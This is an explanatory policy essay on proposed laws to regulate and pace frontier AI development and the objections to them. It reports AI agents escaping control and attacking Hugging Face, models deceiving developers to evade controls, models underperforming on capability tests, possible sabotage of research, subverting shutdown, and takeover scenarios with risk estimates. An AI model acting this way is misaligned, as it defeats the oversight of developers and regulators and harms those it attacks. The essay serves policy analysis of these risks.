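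Anthropic proposes that companies report critical incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. A report can give officials time to intervene before the next training run or test, though it does not stop development by itself. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI chose to pause parts of its training for two weeks. In August some of its largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn.

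The effect of a reporting rule depends on which incidents it covers. Anthropic's definition covers the theft or malicious alteration of model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The July attack did little damage and injured nobody, so under this definition OpenAI might not have had to report it unless it met the deception condition. A narrow definition spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it can exclude the near misses that regulators would most like to study.

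### Testing and audit

Mandatory testing adds a step between training and release. In an audit, outsiders check a company's tests and safety practices, which delays release if the company must wait for their conclusions.

Anthropic's proposal does not generally require companies to wait before releasing a model. Each company would have to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. But the review would concern the company's latest risk report, which might not cover a model due for release the following week.

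The chance of catching a violation, p in the two-company example, depends partly on the evaluator's access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI, and the second, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A law passed now could therefore require useful audits, but they might still miss violations by a company determined to mislead its auditors.

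### Power to block a release

Approval before release affects the schedule most directly, because a company cannot sell a finished model until officials allow it. Amodei wants AI regulation to resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them. Anthropic's framework is milder than this comparison suggests. Companies would not need permission to release a model, but an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

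- the company had not completed or published a required report or evaluation
- its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest
- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the company or the evaluator had found that the company's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then seek a fine, or a ban on deploying further models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict access to models already in use. Fines for failing to test, publish or report would rise with a company's global revenue and repeated violations. A ban can be a stronger deterrent than a fine because the company loses more the longer it takes to comply. A company that expected a ban would have reason to test earlier and leave time to fix problems.

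Anthropic also suggests ways to prevent abuse of this power. Legislators could require the agency to go to court for each penalty, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the four violations. But if the agency could not act on its own view of the risk, it would depend heavily on the evaluators. Companies might look for lenient ones, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random.

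David Sacks warned that an AI agency would create long queues of models waiting for tests and approval. Kahn replied that industries such as restaurants and cars remain competitive under safety rules, but those examples do not show that officials could review new models quickly. Amodei himself says that new drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European regulatory systems, and he wants that process to be faster. Sacks's objection is strong against a licensing system without deadlines but weaker against Anthropic's framework, which lets companies release models without waiting for approval.

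A different weakness of the framework is that none of its listed penalties would stop a company from training a more powerful model. In November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that added speed limits. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that even the June proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

### Liability

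Liability makes a company pay for harm or unlawful conduct, usually after the event. It can delay development earlier if managers postpone a risky test because they fear a lawsuit. A court can also order a company to change how it works, including its training, internal testing and products.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California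 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta must still prove these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

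Bonta's case relies on existing law rather than a new AI statute. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. He argues in part that OpenAI misled the public by promising safeguards and then breaking its own policies. If a court agrees, companies' voluntary statements about safety will carry more legal weight. Companies might respond by promising less, which is one reason to require them by law to publish a safety framework.

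The available fines are small. Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. A court could count the violations differently, for instance by the number of customers misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and obey court orders to change its practices, and the company probably has more to fear from those demands than from the fines.

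Lawsuits work less well against the largest risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between developers and finds that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential, though it acknowledges that nobody could enforce the penalty after such an event. Managers would have little reason to fear a lawsuit they never expected to face, so liability better deters serious accidents that leave courts and companies intact.

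### Could compliance become paperwork?

Companies may satisfy all of these rules on paper without becoming safer. Amodei, drawing on experience with Anthropic's own safety framework, warns that a fixed list of requirements can omit some of the largest risks while items that matter little take 95 percent of the compliance effort. A list fixed by statute would also be slow to correct.

The best reply is to write the duty into law and leave the choice of tests to people who can update them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. Audit findings would expire when the facts behind them changed, and a serious incident or major release would trigger a new review. To keep the auditors themselves from just filling in forms, a separate body, similar to the board that oversees the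 auditors of American public companies, would supervise them and could revoke their accreditation.

This design would make it harder for companies to comply only on paper, but it requires many skilled auditors who do not depend on those companies for their income. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are too few auditors today, and Anthropic says that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist. If a legislature required audits before there were enough qualified auditors, it would either delay releases or accept superficial audits.

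## The case for legal limits on the speed of development

A company that meets every safety requirement can still build more capable models as fast as it likes. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough. He thought companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities, or prevention would fall behind.

The idea of legally limiting the speed of AI development gained support before anyone had worked out how it would operate. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compared it to flattening a curve, but warned that policymakers would choose a flawed version if nobody designed a workable one. The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed designs, starting with four options in August 2026.

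### Why approving each model may not be enough

A company could be required to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and to halt development if they are not persuaded. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, gives several reasons why this would fail. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms and misuse them even if the company never deployed anything dangerous. Waiting until a model looks dangerous is also risky because stopping may take longer than the company expects. And rivals can see a company slowing down now, but they have little reason to believe a promise to stop later.

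Westover's most serious objection is that nobody knows how to show that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could carry on as before with official approval. This is a problem both for Anthropic's June framework, which depends on evaluators' findings, and for speed limits, since officials who cannot measure the risk will not know how much slowing is enough.

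Safety rules may slow development as a side effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, point out that a rule can slow development only by reducing the inputs to AI research, such as computing power or labor, or by making companies use those inputs less efficiently. Most proposals for a speed limit would deliberately reduce the inputs.

### A temporary pause

The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's August draft is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use their computing power only for inference for outside customers. Any chips that customers did not need would sit idle.

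During a pause, companies could not run any research projects, so auditors would not have to decide what each one was for. They would still check that work recorded as serving customers really did so. The government could therefore introduce a pause quickly. The AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap until officials have rules that let training resume.

A company could prepare for a pause by generating training data early and storing it. During the pause, its staff could also keep finding more efficient ways to run models, so that each chip did more work afterward. Safety researchers would lose their computing power too unless the law exempted them, and an exemption would require auditors to tell safety research from other research. The AI Futures Project estimates that if only the United States limited the pace of development, it could gain at most about a year before Chinese companies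 caught up.

Regulators might enforce a pause through chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that blocks training runs above a set number of FLOP, together with a registry of chips and controls on their sale. It favors a compute threshold over tests for dangerous capabilities because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. Some of the hardware is also not ready.

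### Limits on computing power for research

A milder rule would let some frontier research continue. The AI Futures Project suggested that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would still earn money from their existing models.

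Safety research is hard to define, since many projects improve both safety and capabilities. The group would therefore make companies publish the results, and most of the code, instead of asking auditors to judge each project's purpose. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best models for fear of revealing how those models work. To address this, the group would start with a share of about 5 percent, let auditors approve some secrecy, and raise the share once the rule worked.

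The customers' share also has a loophole. An outside firm could use a company's models to produce training data and sell the data back, or the company could train on its own records of customers' use. The AI Futures Project would prohibit both. It would also have the government measure capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. Companies might respond by making their models underperform on the tests. Auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on research tasks, which should bring out any hidden skills.

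In November, Larsen and Dean replaced the two minimum shares with a maximum share for research that improves capabilities. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. Each report would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, so that outsiders could spot mislabeling. In a supplement to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That error would still be large compared with a low limit. If it were 6 percent of all computing power, a company could report using 15 percent for capabilities research while actually using 21 percent.

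In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every speed limit, including those that don't mention computing power, needs verified reports of how companies allocate their computing power. Without these reports, a company could do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid progress driven by AI systems doing research, by about a year. They say a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use it to put a more lasting policy in place. The estimate is rough and depends on their group's own model of how quickly AI will automate research.

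A percentage limit also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. In a hypothetical example, a company has one million chips and uses 64 percent of them, or 640,000, to improve capabilities. A 15 percent limit cuts that to 150,000. If the company later has four million chips, the same limit allows 600,000, almost as many as before the law. Westover suggests avoiding this by fixing the limit at 10 percent of what a company was spending on computing at the end of 2026.

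OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to go beyond certain limits on their models, based partly on perplexity, until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help but prefer other limits. A model that never used the letter Z, for instance, could be very capable and still score badly on ordinary text. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after the first phase of training.

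### Keeping new models out of AI research

As an alternative to minimum shares of computing power, the August draft offers a rule that would let companies use AI to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would not limit the amount of research.

The AI Futures Project sees three advantages in the rule. People would have months to study a new model before it could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for research, so outsiders would learn sooner what AI could do. And the rule would have little effect if AI turned out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt the speedup have less reason to object.

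Auditors would enforce the rule by looking at what models were doing inside a company and deciding whether it counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety work, but a company could disguise ordinary research as any of these. The group would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

In the group's modeling, a deployment delay allows faster progress at first than minimum shares of computing power do, but slower progress later, when AI does more of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, posted with a colleague (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland rates a limit on computing power for AI research and development as about equal to a delay or slightly better. Politics aside, Lifland would combine them, because the limit works immediately and the delay works best later.

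### A limit on risk

Computing power and the age of models are only rough guides to danger. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious option would limit the risk directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from humanity. The government would combine their estimates into a weighted average, using the same weights for every company, and set a maximum for that average.

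In the group's example, which uses invented numbers, AI developed at full speed takes 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of a takeover. To lower that chance to about 40 percent, regulators could allow each of three companies a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. This assumes the dangerous period lasts about 17 months, or 51 company-months in total, which gives a 0.99⁵¹, or roughly 60 percent, chance of avoiding a takeover. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent, so officials would have to tighten the limit as they slowed development.

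Even a 1 percent risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project points this out but thinks getting the risk down to even 1 percent could be very hard.

A limit on assessed risk would encourage precautions that other speed limits do not. A company could lower its assessed risk by using a slower design that people could understand better, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Bias in an assessor's judgment would be hard to prove, much harder than a breach of a computing limit.

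In August, the group called this its best guess at the ideal system but said it needed more preparation. By November, Westover was arguing that risk assessment was too immature to base a slowdown on. He preferred a limit on computing power, a six-month delay before models could be used in AI research, or both.

### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles:

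- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Companies would have to host embedded evaluators.
- A waiting period would limit how quickly companies could use a new model to improve the next one.
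- The government would set capability thresholds, and companies could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety and security.

The outline goes well beyond Anthropic's June framework, but Amodei still rejects a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, and adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability alone is not enough.

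The waiting period is the most specific of the proposed speed limits. Amodei would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors, generation after generation, without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this could increase the risk of people losing control. Amodei treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, and he does not object to companies using AI to write code that filters data, for example, as they have for years.

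Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would make the waiting period longer. He is less supportive of the capability thresholds. Officials would have to decide whether safety had improved enough, and Westover thinks nobody can yet make that kind of judgment reliably. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to keep such decisions from being arbitrary. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments, but he would still rather the government have this power than the companies.

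### How much a waiting period would slow development

Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each generation of its models, and a law makes it wait 75 days before using a new model to help develop the next. If the company makes no progress during the wait, each cycle takes 195 days, and the company develops models at about 62 percent of its earlier rate (120/195).

In practice, work would continue. Researchers could prepare data, run experiments and use older models, and some of the days might go to safety tests that the company would have done anyway. If the company does some of the next generation's work during the wait, the cycle gets shorter by that amount:

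| Normal days of work completed during the wait | Length of cycle | Rate compared with no wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 195 days | 62% |
| 25 | 170 days | 71% |
| 50 | 145 days | 83% |
| 75 | 120 days | 100% |

The effect also depends on how fast the company was moving before the wait. If AI shortened a generation to 30 days, a 75-day wait with no overlap would lengthen the cycle to 105 days and cut the rate of development to 29 percent of what it was. If a generation took a year, the rate would fall only to 83 percent. A fixed wait therefore slows AI research most when it is moving fastest, which is when supporters of the wait most want to slow it.

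The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that AI will pass beyond human control after six more generations and that all work stops during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then gain only 84 days, while six 75-day waits would gain 450.

Lifland's estimates are much lower. He projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Companies could keep working with older models during the wait, which probably explains part of the difference.

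The real delay could be even shorter, because Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, while Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could improve a model in small steps and argue that none of them was significant.

### A California bill with speed limits

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Starting April 1, 2027, it would limit computing power for frontier research and make companies wait before using new models in that research. The bill does not yet give the percentage for the limit or the length of the delay, so its effect is hard to predict. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that it might gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

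Companies could also get around the bill's limits in several ways. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could do its research with smaller ones. Algorithms may already be improving so quickly that a new small model can outperform a large one that is several months old. Startups could use the newest models for AI research without delay, and the results might reach the large companies. The bill also would not require independent checks of companies' computing reports until October 2028, eighteen months after the limits began. Until then, a company could misreport its figures with little risk of detection.

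California senators have also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes it as part of a package introduced the same day.

### Banning superintelligence

Bernie Sanders first tried to slow AI by limiting its supply of computing power. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Companies could still train models in their existing data centers.

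In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to regulate the models directly. Their bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

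It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities, or precursors to superintelligence, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks. It would supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

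People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. These penalties could deter a company that would treat a fine as a business expense. But American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that does not make clear what it prohibits, so the ban and the pause would need clear definitions.

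The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. The wording of the sponsors' summary gives this criticism some support, because existing models already match people at a broad range of tasks, and the definition does not specify how broad the range must be or which people to compare them with. OpenAI's agents also carried out unauthorized cyberattacks in July. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands, which might make some current models illegal. Under the sponsors' summary, however, companies would remove that capability under the agency's supervision and could presumably keep the rest of the model. Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

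Sanders argues that today's AI is already a reason to act. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, he says the heads of the major AI companies admit to not fully understanding their own technology and to losing control of it, and he calls it irresponsible to let them make it more advanced. Casar has also called for a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, which *Reason* reports he considers a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would depend on how companies used AI in their research, so officials would not have to decide whether a model was as intelligent as a person.

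### When to start

Supporters of speed limits disagree about how soon the limits should begin. IFP, a think tank, wants to wait for evidence of danger because slowing AI could delay medical and economic benefits. Under its proposal, experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research posed severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company would come under pressure to move resources to other work only after it crossed a threshold. This approach avoids slowing AI needlessly, but it requires officials to notice the danger and respond before it grows.

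In August, the AI Futures Project was confident that strict limits should begin by the time companies would rather lose all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting immediately was clearly a good idea, while others expected it to make little difference. Starting early would mostly add time before the most dangerous period, and AI would be less able to help with safety research during that added time. But it would also give governments practice at enforcing the limits. If governments waited, they might change their minds, or they might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until AI was well past it.

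The group has since shortened its timelines, and Lifland now wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. One of the group's forecasters puts the median date for AI that can match the best human AI researchers at May 2027, only about a month after SB 27 would take effect.

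Mowshowitz has also changed his mind. In *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he endorses SB 27 but says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, because he feared officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that AI could begin improving itself within a year, and that the risk of bad regulation is worth taking.

Amodei wants limits now but no pause, while Sanders and Casar would pause first and write the detailed rules afterward. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop without waiting for a law, even if its competitors carry on. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down.

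## The case against slowing AI by law

Most opponents of laws to slow AI still want some law to apply to it. They favor a "light touch", in which governments enforce existing laws, add new ones only to fill a proven gap, and leave the pace of development to companies. The White House took this position in its March recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Existing regulators would oversee AI in the industries they already know, and companies could try out new applications in regulatory sandboxes, where officials relax some rules for a supervised trial.

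Kevin Frazier (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would reserve new AI governance for clear market failures and for cases where legal uncertainty holds back important work, as he argues in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*. Economists would count a danger that companies impose on everyone else as a market failure, so even this test leaves room for some safety law. The light-touch position also has political influence. Members of the next Congress want stricter AI laws, but any bill must survive a presidential veto, as Cato's Juan Londoño (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*.

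Critics often run several objections together, though a law can escape one of them and still be open to another.

### What delay costs

If a treatment arrives a year late, some patients die waiting for it, and nobody can identify them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that official approval has held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. The policy analyst Adam Thierer told Congress that AI regulation slows growth and worsens health. These losses may compound, because new ideas build on earlier ones.

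About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a law that delays this by one year would result in roughly 6 million additional deaths, or 0.075 percent of the 8 billion people alive today. Counting only those people, the law would save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the law would have to lower that chance by more than 0.375 points.

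Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at tens of percent will think a year's delay could easily achieve this. Someone who puts the whole risk below 0.05 percent will reject the delay under either assumption. The calculation probably overstates the harm of delay, since many of the people AI would save are old, while a catastrophe would also kill the young. It leaves out income, future generations and any harm short of extinction.

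The case for slowing AI by law assumes that the law would reduce the danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows how much this assumption matters for science in general, though not for AI specifically. In its model, a year of science has a value of 331 if new technology brings no added danger. If it adds a risk of 0.132 percent a year, and pausing science would postpone that danger, the value falls to zero. If the dangerous period has already begun and a pause cannot postpone it, the value at the same level of risk is still 251. A law that slowed AI in one country while equally dangerous models appeared elsewhere would likewise give up benefits for little safety.

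Delay could increase total existential risk. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligent AI might protect people from other threats, such as engineered pathogens. Delaying it tends to make humanity safer only if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined.

The best reply is that a well-designed limit on the speed of AI development would leave existing models on the market. If companies could use only 15 percent of their computing power to improve capabilities, they would have more left to serve hospitals and laboratories. This weakens the objection but does not answer it, because a cure that requires a better model would still come later.

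The length of the delay matters too. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) contrasts AI models, which companies often develop in months, with new aircraft, whose safety reviews take five to nine years. A deadline for reviews would prevent delays that long. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, a federal agency would have to test each frontier model before release, but the company could release the model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. This would limit delays, but if the agency were understaffed, companies could release models before it had finished testing them.

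### Rules written too early

Some critics worry more about legislators choosing the wrong rules than about lost time. In May 2026 Londoño warned against rigid rules that could stifle AI before anyone fully understood its benefits. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* similarly predicts that the definitions and thresholds in New York's RAISE Act will become outdated.

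It is also unclear what a government could certify. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* notes that developers with full access to their own models still cannot eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A certificate of safety would therefore give false reassurance. Westover shares this doubt but would have the law limit computing power instead. Legislators could set such a limit without knowing which safety practices work, so it largely avoids this objection, although they could still choose the wrong number.

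For laws that do prescribe safety practices, a common reply is to make the rules flexible. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, whose remarks appear in GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government*, prefers leashes to guardrails because a dog on a leash can explore in any direction while a person holds the other end.

Flexibility also has drawbacks. Khan observes that an agency free to update its standards is always open to influence from the companies that know the most about the technology. American administrative law offers some protection, since agencies must normally publish a proposed binding rule, take public comments and give reasons for the final version. But this process takes time, and a law has little force until officials have settled its terms. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, according to Khan,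 officials still had not settled the definition of an incident that companies must report.

Bad laws can also outlive the reasons for them. According to an essay in Lawfare, laws are hard to get rid of unless they contain sunset clauses, which make them expire on a set date if legislators don't vote to keep them. But a sunset clause doesn't prevent the damage a bad law does before it expires.

### Who gains from regulation

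David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He described audits and similar duties as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

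The argument that compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones is economically sound. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, but half for a startup with $40 million. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also warn that technical standards captured by large firms can shut out smaller ones, though they support common standards for AI.

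An exemption for small developers answers the objection for the companies it covers, so its value depends on where legislators set the threshold. In October, Sacks complained that a bill written by Anthropic would treat any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier and so would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Adding a financial test, like the one in Anthropic's June framework, would exclude most startups.

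A company that grew past the threshold would still face the full cost all at once. Khan compares this to a tollbooth that startups reach just as they try to join the frontier. At $500 million in revenue, the $20 million cost would take up 4 percent, which would be a burden but probably wouldn't keep the company out. Exemptions also reduce safety, since people can download some small models and remove their safeguards.

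Speed limits affect competition differently from paperwork. A waiting period most holds back the company with the best model, so it would be odd for a market leader to want one if its only aim were to keep rivals out. Limits on computing power can favor the leaders or their rivals, depending on how legislators write them. If every company may use the same percentage of its chips for research, the one with the most chips keeps its advantage. Westover's proposal to base the limit on each company's spending at the end of 2026 would leave a company founded in 2027 with no allowance unless the law made an exception for it. An equal absolute limit for every company would be the hardest to describe as favoring the leaders.

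Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks Amodei's proposals favor Anthropic, but he wants stronger government, not less regulation. He objects to AI companies setting their own pace or designing the system that oversees them. He doubts that evaluators working inside Anthropic could stay independent. The company advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and evaluators who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. If they earned as much as the staff, their pay would come from the same investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

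Exempting startups does not answer this objection. Since Karpf wrote in September, Amodei has asked for licensed testers and a government power to block training, which weakens the charge that he wants the industry to regulate itself. The question of who writes the rules remains. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Legislators could answer much of this objection by starting from proposals that no AI company wrote, such as the AI Futures Project's limits on computing power, and by hiring enough experts to judge them. Public comment on draft rules helps less, because large companies can afford to write the most detailed comments.

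### The power to block models

A government with the power to block dangerous models can also use it against companies it dislikes. Anthropic's dispute with the US government shows that this is a practical concern. In February 2026, the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred the government from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company.

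On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Critics quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) said the controls amounted to licensing. They barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals, so it shut off access for everyone. The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way to get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable 5. But other companies also offered models with advanced hacking abilities, and Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, argued that the government should restrict those too if it thought the danger was real.

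The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By then Anthropic had negotiated privately with the White House. Londoño complains in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026) that nobody outside those talks knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

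This is strong evidence that officials can abuse such powers, but they did it without any statute on AI safety. Londoño opposes drug-style approval but considers it better than what happened, because an agency acting under a statute must give public reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to set clear rules that apply only to significant risks. Such a statute would answer the complaint about arbitrary power only if it also stopped officials from using export controls to get around it, since otherwise it would give them another power to abuse.

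Judicial review reduces the danger but does not remove it. A court blocked the February sanctions, which would have cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the company in court, thinks the sanctions still sent other companies a clear signal to obey. The June controls lasted 18 days, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. A developer that needs permission for its next model may decide that pleasing officials is safer than suing them.

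Officials could also demand, in return for approval, changes to what a model says about politics. Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, warned of the threat to speech two years before the dispute. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argued in October that the government's power to punish AI companies still had few clear limits. The White House framework recommends that Congress stop agencies from pressuring AI companies to change content for partisan reasons, and give Americans a way to seek redress. Congress could write both protections into a safety law.

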